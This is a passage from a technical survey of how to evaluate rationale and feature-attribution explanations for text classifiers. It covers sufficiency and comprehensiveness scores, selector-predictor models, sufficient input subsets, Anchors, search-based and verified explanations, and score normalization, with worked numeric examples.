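| "moron", "regret" | 0.55 | 0.00 | 0.25 |

The top-two cut picks both insults, which is right for comprehensiveness here but wrong for sufficiency, because "liar" adds nothing once "moron" is in the rationale and its score doesn't reflect that. The opposite error occurs when words matter only in combination. For example, "good" in "not good" had a Shapley value of 0, although the prediction depends on it.

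*What made you do this?* (Carter, Mueller and colleagues, 2018) measured how much this matters in practice. The study took beer reviews that a small recurrent network had rated highly for aroma, and added words in order of attribution until those words alone (the rationale) kept the predicted rating above 0.85. The median rationale needed 7.7% of the text with Integrated Gradients and 7.2% with LIME, compared with 3.9% for a search that tested sets of words directly. Integrated Gradients needed up to 89.7% of a review, while the search needed at most 17.3%. Cutting the attribution rationales to the length that the search had found often lowered the predicted rating far below 0.85.

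### Training a model to select its own evidence

Lei and colleagues did without scores by building the selection into the model. The selector network reads the whole text and gives each word a probability of selection. It then draws a mask *z*, with 1 for each selected word and 0 for the rest, and the predictor network reads only the selected words. If the correct rating is *y*, the cost of a mask is

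(prediction from the selected words − *y*)² + λ₁ Σ zₜ + λ₂ Σ |zₜ − zₜ₋₁|.

The squared term penalizes prediction error, and the λ₁ term penalizes each selected word. The λ₂ term favors whole phrases over scattered words by penalizing each boundary between selected and unselected text.

For the beer reviews, Lei and colleagues set λ₁ between 0.0002 and 0.0004 and made λ₂ twice as large. Suppose λ₁ is 0.0003 and the explanation is a six-word phrase from the middle of a five-star review, where five stars count as 1.00. The length penalty is 6 × 0.0003 = 0.0018, and the penalty for the phrase's two boundaries is 2 × 0.0006 = 0.0012. If the predictor outputs 0.95, the squared error is 0.0025 and the total loss is 0.0055. If adding a separate four-word phrase raised the prediction to 0.96, the error would fall by 0.0009 but the penalties would rise by 0.0024, so training discourages the addition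 and favors a reduced explanation.

A review of 145 words, about the average length, has 2¹⁴⁵ possible masks, too many to compare. Lei and colleagues drew a few masks for each review, scored them on the training objective, and adjusted the selector to make masks with better scores more likely.

The test of the rationales used 994 reviews in which people had marked the sentences about each aspect of the beer. Of the words selected for appearance, 96.3% were in sentences about appearance. The figures were 95.1% for smell and 80.2% for palate. Selecting words by the attention weights of a comparison model gave 80.6%, 88.4% and 65.3%. These figures measure plausibility, and leaving out other relevant sentences doesn't lower them.

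This method requires building and training the model to produce rationales, so it can't explain a model already in use. Once trained, the model gives a rationale with every prediction, and the rationale is sufficient by construction because the predictor sees nothing else. But that guarantee covers only the predictor. The selector has read the whole text, so the two networks can still develop the kind of code that Yu and colleagues described. *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization* (2025) warns that joint training risks such spurious correlations even when the dataset is clean.

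Training can also be unstable. *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction* (2020) points to the variance from sampling such a large space of masks. *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (2021) reports much more stable training when a target for the share of selected words replaces a penalty on each selected word, and *Are Shortest Rationales the Best Explanations for Human Understanding?* (2022) fixes the number of selected words. *Breaking Free from MMI* (2025) still treats the basic design as the standard framework.

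### Searching the discarded text

To get a full explanation from this design, Carton and colleagues added a second predictor, which reads only the words that the selector left out. The selector's cost gained a fourth term:

λ₃ (second predictor's output on the leftover text − its output on a blank text)².

Suppose the selector marks "moron" but not "liar", and the second predictor outputs 0.85 for the remaining text and 0.05 for a blank one. With λ₃ = 1, as in the paper, the penalty is 0.80² = 0.64. Marking "liar" as well would add only 0.0075 in length and boundary penalties under the paper's settings, so the objective now favors including the redundant insult.

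However, the second predictor could infer the label from gaps in the leftover text, even if every insult were gone, because the selector removes words mainly from comments that contain attacks. Carton and colleagues therefore sorted each training batch by label and gave about half the comments the mask of the comment at the opposite end of the order. A harmless comment could then have the gaps of an abusive one, and an abusive comment could keep its insults, so gaps no longer revealed the label. The labels stayed correct, so the swaps might slow the second predictor's learning but shouldn't mislead it.

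Carton and colleagues also lowered the model's default prediction, which it makes when the rationale is empty. With ordinary random initialization, this default is about 0.5. An empty rationale for a harmless comment would then have a squared error of 0.25, and the selector would have to mark harmless words just to lower the prediction. They instead set the output layer's bias to ln(0.05/0.95) = −2.94, which makes the default 0.05 and the error 0.0025, so the model can leave a harmless comment unmarked.

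They trained the models on roughly 100,000 Wikipedia comments. They then compared the models' rationales with the words that 40 students had marked in 540 test comments, counting a word as part of an attack if most of its annotators had marked it. Precision is the share of the model's selected words that the students had marked, and recall is the share of marked words that the model selected.

| Rationales from | Precision | Recall |
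|---|---|---|
| Original design of Lei and colleagues | 0.38 | 0.52 |
| Same, with default output 0.05 | 0.48 | 0.49 |
| Same, with default output 0.05 and second predictor | 0.48 | 0.58 |
| Average student | 0.62 | 0.57 |

The new default raised precision, and adding the second predictor raised recall without lowering precision. These latter results aren't purely due to the second predictor, because the researchers also retuned the length penalty, setting it to 2.5 times its previous value. All three versions classified 95% of comments correctly, so the fuller rationales didn't make the predictions less accurate.

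The recall of 0.52 for the original design is surprisingly high for a method that should stop at one insult. To find out why, Carton and colleagues took rationales with several separate phrases and removed one phrase at a time. In the version with the 0.05 default but no second predictor, 65% of the removals improved the training objective, so those phrases were unnecessary. But the other 35% worsened it so much that the average removal was harmful. Marking extra phrases therefore reduced the risk of dropping one that mattered. A network trained to give reduced explanations may include redundant evidence anyway, but not reliably enough for anyone to treat its output as complete.

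The model with the second predictor still missed sarcastic attacks. The fixed default also needs a task with a natural "nothing found" answer, which a beer rating doesn't have.

### Sufficient input subsets

Carter and colleagues' search works on a trained model and needs only the model's outputs. The user chooses a threshold τ, and any output at or above τ counts as the same decision. A sufficient input subset is a set of features that keeps the output at or above τ by itself, and from which no feature can be dropped without the output falling below τ. The procedure has three steps.

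1. Start with all the words. Try masking each remaining word, and remove the one whose absence leaves the output highest. Repeat until no words are left, and record the order.
2. Start from an empty text and put the words back in reverse order, beginning with the last one removed, until the output reaches τ. These words are one sufficient input subset.
3. Mask that subset in the original text. If the remaining words still give an output of at least τ, repeat steps 1 and 2 on them. Otherwise stop.

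Take the invented review "Not bad. Superb." and suppose a sentiment model gives these probabilities for the positive class.

| Words kept | Probability of positive |
|---|---|
| not, bad, superb | 0.97 |
| not, superb | 0.92 |
| not, bad | 0.80 |
| bad, superb | 0.75 |
| superb | 0.95 |
| not | 0.40 |
| bad | 0.10 |
| none | 0.40 |

Let τ be 0.70. Removing "bad" leaves a score of 0.92, higher than removing either other word would, so "bad" is removed first. Removing "not" as well leaves 0.95, so "not" is removed second and "superb" last. Step 2 restores "superb" first. That word alone gives a score of 0.95, which is above τ, so {superb} is a sufficient subset.

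With "superb" masked, "not bad" still gives 0.80, so the search starts again. This time it removes "bad" first, because "not" alone gives 0.40 and "bad" alone gives only 0.10. Putting back "not" isn't enough, but adding "bad" gives 0.80, so {not, bad} is another sufficient subset. The search then stops because no words remain.

Each subset is a reduced explanation. The collection also shows where the input is redundant, because it records that "superb" was enough on its own and so was "not bad", which a single list of the three words wouldn't show. The collection comes close to a full explanation too, since masking all the subsets together always takes the output below τ. For most of the beer reviews, Carter and colleagues found one or two subsets.

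Step 1 continues to the last word even if the output falls below τ on the way, because the output can recover. In one image of a handwritten 9, stopping at the first drop would have left a much larger set of pixels than the full sweep did. The search guarantees that no single feature can be dropped from a subset, but because it is greedy, the subset may not be the smallest possible.

The number of model evaluations grows with the square of the number of features. For a text of 145 words, the first sweep alone takes 10,585 evaluations, although a graphics processor can run many of them at once. Near the end of each sweep, the model also processes texts with almost every word masked, which may be unlike anything in its training data.

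Because the subsets can't share features, the collection can omit evidence. In the earlier example of a comment with three mild insults, of which the model needs two, the search finds one pair and then stops without reporting the third insult, because it isn't enough by itself. *Minimal Witness Reinforcement Learning* (Tsui, Ye and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of a server that goes down if its power supply fails, if both its disks fail, or if one disk and the processor fail. If all four parts have failed, there are four minimal explanations: the power supply alone, and every pair from the two disks and the processor. A search for disjoint subsets would return the power supply and only one of the pairs.

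Tsui and colleagues train a model to propose sets in batches, and reward each successful proposal only for what it adds to the others. They assume that any set containing a sufficient set is also sufficient. A proposal with an unnecessary element therefore gets no reward when the smaller set is also in the batch, while a new minimal set gets one even if it overlaps with the rest. On logical formulas with known answers, this method recovered most of the minimal sets, while methods that judged each proposal alone recovered at most a quarter. The other tests used chemical reactions and the internal components of a small language model, not input text. The assumption may not hold for text, since "good" is sufficient for a positive prediction but "not good" isn't.

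### Anchors

Sufficient input subsets test each set of words against one masked version of the text. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Anchors*, test it against many random variations. An anchor is a rule such as "the text contains 'superb'". Its precision is the share of variations containing the anchor's words that the model puts in the original class. Its coverage is the share of all variations to which the rule applies. The aim is to

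maximize coverage(A) subject to precision(A) ≥ 1 − ε,

where ε is usually 0.05, according to *A Sea of Words* (2022). The default implementation for text looks for the shortest anchor instead, because coverage is expensive to compute and short anchors tend to have more of it.

*MAnchors* (2025), which speeds up the method by reusing earlier rules, describes the search. It starts with an empty rule, tries adding each available condition, and estimates the precision of each resulting rule by sampling. If any of these rules are precise enough, the search returns the one among them with the highest coverage. Otherwise, it keeps the most precise rule and adds another condition.

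Suppose each variation of the example review keeps each word outside the anchor with probability one half, and the model predicts "positive" for outputs above 0.5. The rule "superb" has a precision of 1, because all four texts in the table that contain the word are positive. "Not" and "bad" each have a precision of 0.75. The search therefore returns "superb" after one round. It never reports "not bad", which also has a precision of 1 but has a coverage of only one quarter, compared with one half for "superb".

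An anchor is both a reduced explanation and a rule about other inputs. In a user study, Ribeiro and colleagues found that anchors helped people predict a model's behavior on new cases more precisely than linear explanations did. However, an anchor's precision measures only how often the predicted class stays the same. If the model's confidence fell from 0.97 to 0.51 in every variation, the anchor would still have perfect precision, but its sufficiency score would be poor.

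Whether an anchor is sufficient also depends heavily on how the variations are made. Bassan, Eliav and Gur (2025), in *Explain Yourself, Briefly!*, ran Anchors on film reviews with a classifier based on BERT, a small language model from 2018. The anchors made up 1.12% of the text on average. They preserved the prediction for 89.1% of reviews when random words replaced the rest of the text, but for only 39.6% when mask tokens replaced it. The search took 22 seconds on average, and for a fifth of the reviews it failed to finish within ten minutes.

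### Optimizing the scores directly

One can search directly for the subset of words with the best sufficiency or comprehensiveness score. For a text of ten words, a computer can try all 1,024 subsets. For longer texts, Hase and colleagues proposed Parallel Local Search, which runs ten searches side by side and keeps the best subset found. Each search starts from a random subset of the required size and computes its score. It then tries neighboring subsets that it hasn't tried before, moving to one only if the score improves. Optimizing sufficiency gives a reduced explanation, while optimizing comprehensiveness gives something closer to a full one, provided that the size limit leaves room for all the evidence.

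Hase and colleagues compared this search with established methods on six text classification datasets, typically allowing each method 1,000 passes through the model per explanation. They averaged sufficiency scores over rationales that kept 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of the words, and comprehensiveness scores over rationales that removed the same shares. The figures below are for BERT models also trained on partly masked texts, so that such inputs were no longer out-of-distribution. The task in SNLI is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, and in BoolQ it is to answer yes-or-no questions about a passage.

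| Method | SNLI SUFF (lower is better) | SNLI COMP (higher is better) | BoolQ SUFF (lower is better) | BoolQ COMP (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.33 | 0.43 | 0.09 | 0.12 |
| Anchors | 0.31 | 0.49 | 0.06 | 0.15 |
| LIME | 0.27 | 0.75 | −0.02 | 0.36 |
| Random search | 0.15 | 0.85 | −0.03 | 0.32 |
| Parallel Local Search | 0.14 | 0.86 | −0.04 | 0.48 |

Across the main comparisons, which also covered models with ordinary training, Parallel Local Search improved on LIME by up to 0.217 in sufficiency and 0.208 in comprehensiveness. It had the best sufficiency score in all ten comparisons and the best comprehensiveness score in nine. The exception was MultiRC, a reading comprehension dataset, where LIME scored 0.29 and Parallel Local Search scored 0.27.

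More strikingly, random search, which tries random subsets and keeps the best one, beat LIME on sufficiency in nine of ten comparisons. Someone who wants a subset with a good score and can run 1,000 passes has little reason to take the top *k* of an attribution vector.

The comparison favors the search methods because they optimize the same quantity on which they are scored, whereas Anchors looks for stable predictions under random changes and LIME fits a linear model. A better score shows that the search did better on that specific metric, and any flaw in the metric carries over to the explanation. For example, marking only "not" in "not good" gets a better comprehensiveness score.

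### Networks that output sufficient reasons

All these searches start afresh for every input. Bassan and colleagues instead train a network to produce a small sufficient subset along with each prediction. Unlike the predictor of Lei and colleagues, this network makes its prediction from the whole input. It also gives each feature a number between 0 and 1, and the features at or above a cutoff form the rationale. During training, the network then runs again with the other features masked. The loss is

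L = L_pred + λ L_faith + ξ L_card,

where L_pred penalizes wrong predictions, L_faith penalizes a masked run that departs from the network's own original prediction, and L_card penalizes large rationales. Masking can mean a fixed token, random values, or the most damaging small changes that an attack algorithm can find.

On film reviews, the version trained with mask tokens produced rationales that preserved the prediction in 98.05% of cases, taking about a thousandth of a second for each. Sufficient input subsets did almost as well (97.89%) but took 15 seconds. On SNLI, the version trained with mask tokens preserved the prediction in 95.88% of cases, compared with 49.29% for sufficient input subsets. Classification accuracy fell by less than one percentage point on both text datasets, but by 4.7 points on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. Training takes at least twice the usual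 computation.

These rationales weren't very concise for text. They covered 29% of the words in the film reviews and 39% in SNLI, compared with 23% and 13% for sufficient input subsets. With random replacement words in training, they covered 50% and 54%. Bassan and colleagues observed on images of digits that when the penalty on size is close to zero, the size settles at 50% because the network keeps an arbitrary half of the input from its random starting point. The text rationales may have a similar problem. The comparison is also between differently trained models, so it shows that a model can be built to produce sufficient rationales quickly, but not that this method explains an existing model better.

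### Guaranteed sufficiency

Sampling and masking test only some of the values that the omitted features could take. A neural network verifier is a program that can prove that a prediction holds for every permitted value, usually within a fixed distance of the original input. The standard procedure, described in *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (2026), starts with all the features and tries to remove them one at a time. It removes a feature if the verifier proves that the remaining features are still sufficient.

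The result depends on the order in which words are dropped. If masking were the only change to check, dropping "superb" first from "Not bad. Superb." would leave "not bad", and neither of those words could then be dropped. Dropping "bad" first would lead to "superb" alone. Both results are minimal sufficient subsets, but only "superb" is cardinally minimal, meaning it is the smallest sufficient set.

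For a general neural network, finding the smallest set takes exponentially many calls to the verifier in the worst case, and each call is itself an NP-hard problem. Bassan and colleagues prove that even approximating the smallest size can be intractable. Recent work therefore makes the calls faster or restricts the model. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025) runs the verifier on a smaller network whose outputs enclose those of the original. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026) uses the similarity between successive calls, which differ only in which features are fixed.

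The problem is easy if the model adds up a separate contribution from each feature. Suppose a score is 2.0 above the decision boundary, and changing features 1 to 4 could lower it by at most 0.3, 0.9, 1.1 and 1.5 respectively. Leaving features 1 and 2 free could lower the score by at most 1.2, so the decision can't change. Freeing feature 3 as well could lower it by 2.3, which is enough to change the decision. The smallest guaranteed explanation is therefore features 3 and 4, the two with the largest possible effects. Because the features don't interact, picking the *k* features with the largest possible effects gives the best set of *k*.

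Refaeli, Elboher and colleagues (2026), in *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?*, prove that the general difficulty returns even if features interact only in groups of a small fixed size. They recover efficient methods for models whose interacting groups overlap very little, and for a stricter definition of sufficiency in which a feature that belongs to several groups may take a different value in each of them at once. In their example, a free feature contributes −2 to one group and 3 to another at one value, and the contributions swap at its other value. The true total is always 1, which is positive, but the stricter test rejects the explanation because it allows −2 from both groups, for a total of −4.

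An explanation that passes the stricter test is always sufficient, though it may be larger than necessary. Across nine benchmarks, these methods gave significantly smaller explanations than the greedy procedure, often in less time. All of them are still reduced explanations, so a reader who sees a proof that "superb" is enough doesn't learn that "not bad" would also have been enough.

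## Computing the two scores

Scoring an attribution method takes six steps.

1. Run the model on the whole input. Record the predicted class and its probability, and use this class for every later query.
2. Rank the features by attribution score, from most to least important.
3. Choose one or more lengths, such as the top 10% and top 20% of the words.
4. At each length, query the model twice: once with only the top features, and once with everything except them.
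5. Compute the sufficiency and comprehensiveness scores. Average them over the lengths, and then over the inputs in the test set.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 with the features in random order, several times over, and average the results.

With five lengths, each input takes 11 model evaluations, not counting those that produced the attributions. Ten random orders add another 100, but they are worth including because they show what a ranking made without information about the model would score.

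### Averaging over lengths

A single cutoff can favor one method by accident. DeYoung and colleagues therefore also averaged each score over the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50% of tokens (words or pieces of words). They called the result the area over the perturbation curve, or AOPC. If one plots the model's confidence against the share of text removed, the average fall corresponds to the area between the starting level and the curve. For comprehensiveness, the formula is

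1/(|B| + 1) × Σ [ s(x) − s(Rₖ removed) ], summed from k = 0 to |B|,

where |B| is the number of lengths and Rₖ is the rationale at the *k*th length. Five lengths therefore give six terms and a divisor of six. The natural reading is that R₀ is an empty rationale. Removing nothing adds 0 to the comprehensiveness sum, but keeping nothing adds the model's entire fall to its output for an empty text to the sufficiency sum.

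These percentages can also amount to less than one token in short texts. The average input in one of ERASER's datasets has 16 tokens, so the top 1% is 0.16 of a token and the top 5% is 0.8. Rounding down would leave an empty rationale at both percentages, and rounding up would select the same single token both times.

An invented 100-word comment with five insults illustrates how much the lengths matter. Either "moron" alone or the four milder insults together are enough for the model to flag the comment. The other 95 words have no effect.

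| Insults the model sees | Probability of an attack |
|---|---|
| All five | 0.95 |
| "moron" and three milder ones | 0.94 |
| "moron" and two milder ones | 0.93 |
| "moron" | 0.90 |
| Four milder ones | 0.85 |
| Two milder ones | 0.50 |
| One milder one | 0.30 |
| None | 0.05 |

The reduced explanation marks only "moron", and the full explanation marks all five insults. When each is scored at its own length, the reduced explanation has a sufficiency score of 0.05 and a comprehensiveness score of 0.10, and the full explanation has a sufficiency score of 0.00 and a comprehensiveness score of 0.90.

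Scoring rationales at other lengths requires a ranking of all the words, which a rationale doesn't provide. Suppose the reduced ranking puts "moron" first and orders the rest arbitrarily, with two of the milder insults falling between 11th and 20th place and the other two between 21st and 50th. The full ranking starts with the five insults in the order they appear in the comment, which puts "moron" fifth.

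| Words in the rationale | Reduced SUFF (lower is better) | Full SUFF (lower is better) | Reduced COMP (higher is better) | Full COMP (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.65 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| 5 | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| 10 | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| 20 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.45 | 0.90 |
| 50 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Average | 0.03 | 0.13 | 0.33 | 0.72 |

Which of the two rankings scores better depends on the lengths an evaluator includes. Averaged over all five lengths, the reduced ranking scores better on sufficiency and the full ranking scores better on comprehensiveness. At one word, the reduced ranking scores better on both. Without the one-word row, the full ranking scores better on both, with averages of 0.00 against 0.03 for sufficiency and 0.90 against 0.39 for comprehensiveness.

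Adding the empty rationale and dividing by six doesn't change which ranking does better on each score, because both rankings get the same extra term. But it raises the reduced ranking's sufficiency score from 0.03 to 0.18, so averages that include the empty rationale aren't comparable with averages that leave it out.

### ERASER's results

DeYoung and colleagues published their first scores in 2020. Five of the seven classifiers combined BERT with a recurrent layer. The other two, for Evidence Inference and BoolQ, used an older kind of word representation because the documents were too long for BERT. The researchers ranked tokens by LIME, simple gradients and the model's attention weights, and also in ten random orders.

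| Dataset and task | Average tokens | LIME SUFF | Random SUFF | LIME COMP | Random COMP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence Inference (results of clinical trials) | 4,761 | −0.128 | −0.026 | 0.006 | −0.001 |
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) | 3,583 | −0.154 | 0.005 | 0.028 | 0.000 |
| Movie Reviews (sentiment) | 774 | 0.093 | 0.330 | 0.187 | 0.058 |
| FEVER (checking claims against Wikipedia) | 327 | 0.014 | 0.122 | 0.212 | 0.034 |
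| MultiRC (reading comprehension) | 303 | −0.079 | 0.081 | 0.213 | 0.029 |
| CoS-E (commonsense questions) | 28 | 0.143 | 0.224 | 0.223 | 0.072 |
| e-SNLI (whether one sentence follows from another) | 16 | 0.389 | 0.487 | 0.437 | 0.081 |

LIME had the best score of the four rankings for both sufficiency and comprehensiveness on six of the seven datasets. Gradients did better on Evidence Inference. Attention agreed best with the human rationales on five datasets, but LIME had a better comprehensiveness score than attention on all seven.

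The random columns give a baseline for the other scores. On e-SNLI, random tokens had a sufficiency score of 0.487, worse than LIME's 0.389 but better than attention's 0.583. Short texts therefore account for much of why LIME's score looks poor. On Evidence Inference and BoolQ, every comprehensiveness score was below 0.05. The classifiers for those two datasets also did poorly at their tasks, with F1 scores (which combine precision and recall) of 0.429 and 0.471, so the low comprehensiveness scores may reflect the classifiers more than the attribution methods.

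DeYoung and colleagues didn't compute either score for models that select a rationale first and predict from it alone, because they regarded those models as faithful by construction. They compared the selected rationales only with human ones. Agreement varied widely. A pair of BERT models, one selecting sentences and the other predicting from them, had a token-level F1 of 0.812 on FEVER but 0.134 on BoolQ.

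### Why different models need different scales

Comparing attribution methods on one model is fairly safe, but comparing scores across models is not. Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2024), in *Normalized AOPC*, demonstrated this with models simple enough to have known attributions. Two of them add up four features, each equal to 1:

f₁ = 0.2x₁ + 0.3x₂ + 0.1x₃ + 0.4x₄

f₂ = 0.0x₁ + 0.1x₂ + 0.7x₃ + 0.2x₄

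Both models output 1, and the coefficients are the correct attributions. Comprehensiveness is the average fall in output after each removal when features are removed from most to least important. In f₁ the falls are 0.4, 0.7, 0.9 and 1.0, which average 0.75. In f₂ they are 0.7, 0.9, 1.0 and 1.0, which average 0.90. Removing the least important features first gives sufficiency scores of 0.50 for f₁ and 0.35 for f₂. Both explanations are perfect, but f₂ scores better on both criteria because it relies on fewer features.

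Redundancy has a similar effect. Edin and colleagues also built a model in which either feature of a pair is enough,

f₃ = 0.7(x₁ or x₂) + 0.3(x₃ or x₄),

and a model f₄ with "and" in place of "or", which needs both features of each pair. No ranking of the features can give f₃ a comprehensiveness score above 0.60, because removing the first member of a pair changes nothing. For f₄ the maximum is 0.925. The best possible sufficiency scores are 0.325 and 0.65, so redundancy makes high comprehensiveness harder to reach and low sufficiency easier.

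The highest attainable comprehensiveness score also varies between trained models. On short Yelp reviews of restaurants and shops, it averaged about 0.3 for one model and 0.8 for another, so a score of 0.25 would be close to perfect for the first and poor for the second. Edin and colleagues found eleven papers at leading venues that had compared such scores across models, and they argue that researchers may need to re-evaluate those findings.

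### Normalizing the scores

An earlier remedy deals with one source of these differences, the model's default prediction. Carton, Rathore and Tan (2020), in *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales*, measured each score against what the model does with an empty input. (Carton had also led the 2018 work on Wikipedia comments.) They first reversed the sufficiency score so that higher is better for both criteria, and counted any rise in confidence as no change:

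Suff(R) = 1 − max(0, p(full) − p(rationale only))

Comp(R) = max(0, p(full) − p(rationale removed))

Here *p* is the probability of the originally predicted class. The null difference is the fall in that probability when the model gets no input at all:

NullDiff = max(0, p(full) − p(empty)).

The normalized scores are then

NormSuff(R) = [Suff(R) − Suff(empty)] / [1 − Suff(empty)]

NormComp(R) = Comp(R) / Comp(all),

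where "empty" is the rationale with no words and "all" is the rationale with every word. Both denominators equal the null difference. Carton and colleagues also cut off the results at 0 and 1.

Suppose p(full) = 0.95, p(empty) = 0.60, p(rationale only) = 0.90 and p(rationale removed) = 0.75. The null difference is 0.35. The reversed sufficiency score is 0.95 for the rationale and 0.65 for an empty one, so

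NormSuff = (0.95 − 0.65) / 0.35 = 0.857.

The unnormalized comprehensiveness score is 0.20, so

NormComp = 0.20 / 0.35 = 0.571.

Evidence in the text raises the model's confidence 0.35 above its default. The rationale alone recovers 86% of that rise, and removing the rationale eliminates 57% of it.

If p(empty) were 0.05 and the other three probabilities stayed the same, normalized sufficiency would be 0.85/0.90 = 0.944 and normalized comprehensiveness would be 0.20/0.90 = 0.222. The fall of 0.20 is over half of the first model's total drop from full to empty input, but less than a quarter of the second model's.

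This normalization becomes unstable when p(empty) is close to p(full). If p(full) is 0.96 and p(empty) is 0.95, a change of 0.005 in the model's output on a partial input moves the normalized score by 0.5. If the model is at least as confident with no input as with the full input, the denominator is 0 and the score is undefined. Evaluators need a rule for such inputs, which will be common whenever the model predicts its default class.

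The empty input also can't correct for how a model combines its features. Edin and colleagues' four small models all output 1 for the full input and 0 for an empty one. Their null differences are all 1, so dividing by them changes nothing. Edin and colleagues instead use the lowest and highest averages that any ranking of the features could get for the same model and input:

normalized score = (score − lowest) / (highest − lowest).

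The limits are 0.50 and 0.75 for f₁, and 0.35 and 0.90 for f₂. The correct attributions now get a comprehensiveness score of 1 and a sufficiency score of 0 in both models. A lower sufficiency score is still better here, unlike in Carton and colleagues' version.

Finding the exact limits requires trying every order of the words, and 12 words have about 479 million orders. Edin and colleagues therefore use a beam search, which builds an order one word at a time and keeps only the best candidates at each step. With five candidates, a text of 100 words took about a minute on a fast graphics processor, and one of 512 tokens took about ten minutes. News articles needed 1,000 candidates before the limits stopped changing.

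In a test with twelve classifiers and eight attribution methods, normalizing the scores hardly changed the order of the methods within a model. The rank correlation between raw and normalized results was at least 0.81 on all five datasets of longer texts. The order of the models changed much more, with correlations as low as 0.25 for comprehensiveness on news articles and 0.43 for sufficiency on film reviews. Raw scores are therefore usually good enough for choosing an attribution method for one model, but comparing two models requires normalized scores, even if the models differ only in the random seed used for training.

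### How human rationales score

Carton and colleagues used their scores to test the common assumption that rationales marked by people are a gold standard for those produced by machines. They trained four kinds of classifier on each of six datasets with human rationales. The most accurate was RoBERTa, a 2019 successor to BERT.

The human rationales often scored poorly. With RoBERTa, their sufficiency before normalizing, where 1 is perfect, was 0.77 for e-SNLI, 0.85 for MultiRC, and about the same as that for SST, a set of short film review excerpts. Comprehensiveness ranged from about 0.3 to 0.5 across the six datasets. It was highest for e-SNLI and second highest for Movie Reviews, although the Movie Reviews annotators had marked only 11.3% of the words and had not been asked to mark all the evidence. On five of the six datasets, the human rationales were less sufficient for RoBERTa than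 for logistic regression or a random forest, which are much simpler and less accurate models.

Four individual cases illustrate different reasons for a low score. Higher is better in both columns.

| Case | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER: an album came out in 1997 | 0.005 | 0.224 | The annotators left out the album's title |
| Wikipedia comment with two attacks | 1.000 | 0.001 | They marked only one of the attacks |
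| e-SNLI: a man sitting on a couch is lying down | 0.002 | 0.999 | The model hadn't learned that sitting rules out lying down |
| Wikipedia comment: "makes sense . have a good one ." | 0.971 | 0.000 | There was no attack to mark, and the model's default is "no attack" |

In the first two cases the rationale is incomplete. In the third, it would be enough for a person but not for the model. The last case comes from the scoring, because an empty rationale is almost perfectly sufficient for a model that predicts "no attack" when given no text. Normalizing the scores corrected this, reducing the sufficiency of rationales for harmless comments to a low level. It also removed most of a gap in FEVER, where rationales for refuted claims had seemed more comprehensive than those for supported ones. A similar gap between classes remained in Movie Reviews and MultiRC, so the models' default predictions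 can't explain it.

Lower confidence didn't always mean worse predictions. When RoBERTa read only the human rationales, its accuracy fell on e-SNLI and SST but rose on MultiRC, even though SST and MultiRC had almost the same sufficiency score. The surrounding text in MultiRC may have made the model more confident without making it more accurate. An evaluator who wants to know whether a rationale supports correct answers should therefore also measure accuracy.

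The scores also depended on when training stopped. RoBERTa's accuracy settled after one pass through the training data, but the sufficiency and comprehensiveness of the same human rationales kept changing. Most of these changes were small, but Carton and colleagues warn that they could change which method scores better in a close comparison.

### Fidelity curves

A rationale can score well on both measures even if it contains unnecessary words, since the whole text would also score well. Carton and colleagues therefore remove randomly chosen words from the rationale, increasing the share removed from 0 to 100% in steps of five percentage points. They recompute the normalized scores at each step and average over several random draws. Each removed word becomes part of the text outside the rationale, so it can still support the prediction when the model reads only that text.

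The two earlier examples produce opposite curves. In the comment with two redundant insults, the rationale containing both words has a normalized score of 1 on each criterion. Dropping one insult leaves sufficiency at 0.98, because the other insult is enough to support the prediction. Comprehensiveness falls to 0.02, because the dropped insult is now outside the rationale and still supports the prediction. In "not good", dropping either word lowers sufficiency from 1 to 0, but comprehensiveness stays at 1, because neither word on its own supports a negative prediction.

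Moving irrelevant words from a rationale back to the rest of the text changes neither sufficiency nor comprehensiveness. If a rationale has only a few words and each is predictive, removing them lowers both scores quickly.

| Property of the rationale | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness | Human rationales with this pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redundancy | Falls slowly | Falls fast | Wikipedia comments, SST, Movie Reviews |
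| Dependence between words | Falls fast | Falls slowly | e-SNLI, and MultiRC after an initial fast fall |
| Irrelevant words | Falls slowly | Falls slowly | None |
| Brevity | Falls fast | Falls fast | FEVER |

The pattern makes sense because reviews and abusive comments tend to be repetitive, while a MultiRC rationale consists of two to four sentences that a reader has to combine. FEVER is less clear. Its curves indicate brevity according to the researchers' key, but in the text they attribute the curves to irrelevance. With only six datasets, they couldn't separate the effect of the task from that of the instructions to annotators.

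### Equal token budgets

Some explanations mark pairs of words or phrases. For example, an explanation for a model that checks claims against a source might link "the most populous county in the USA" in one text to "Los Angeles County" in the other. That link covers ten words, whereas the top item of an ordinary attribution vector covers one, so comparing the top item of each would mostly measure how many words it covers.

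In *Evaluating Input Feature Explanations through a Unified Diagnostic Evaluation Framework*, Sun, Atanasova and Augenstein (2024) give every form of explanation the same token budget. For each input, they count the distinct tokens in the top *k* phrase pairs, then take single tokens or token pairs from the top of the other rankings until these cover the same number. In the example, the budget of ten words allows ten single words or five word pairs that share no words. The baseline is a random selection of similar size.

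Their scores track changes in the predicted class instead of changes in confidence. Comprehensiveness is 1 if removing the tokens changes the predicted class and 0 otherwise. By their formula, sufficiency is 1 if the tokens alone preserve the class, so higher is better, but they label lower as better in the captions of their detailed results. These scores are also less sensitive than ERASER's. In the worked example for normalization, removing the rationale lowered the probability from 0.95 to 0.75, but with two classes the prediction stays the same, so comprehensiveness would be 0.

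Sun and colleagues tested two small language models, BERT and BART, on SNLI and FEVER with three attribution techniques. Single tokens were the most comprehensive form in seven of the twelve combinations of model, dataset and technique, and token pairs were in the other five. Phrase pairs were the most sufficient form in seven of the twelve. The researchers attribute both results to the context in a phrase, which adds meaning but which the prediction doesn't depend on. But on FEVER, token pairs and phrase pairs did little or no better than random tokens on sufficiency.

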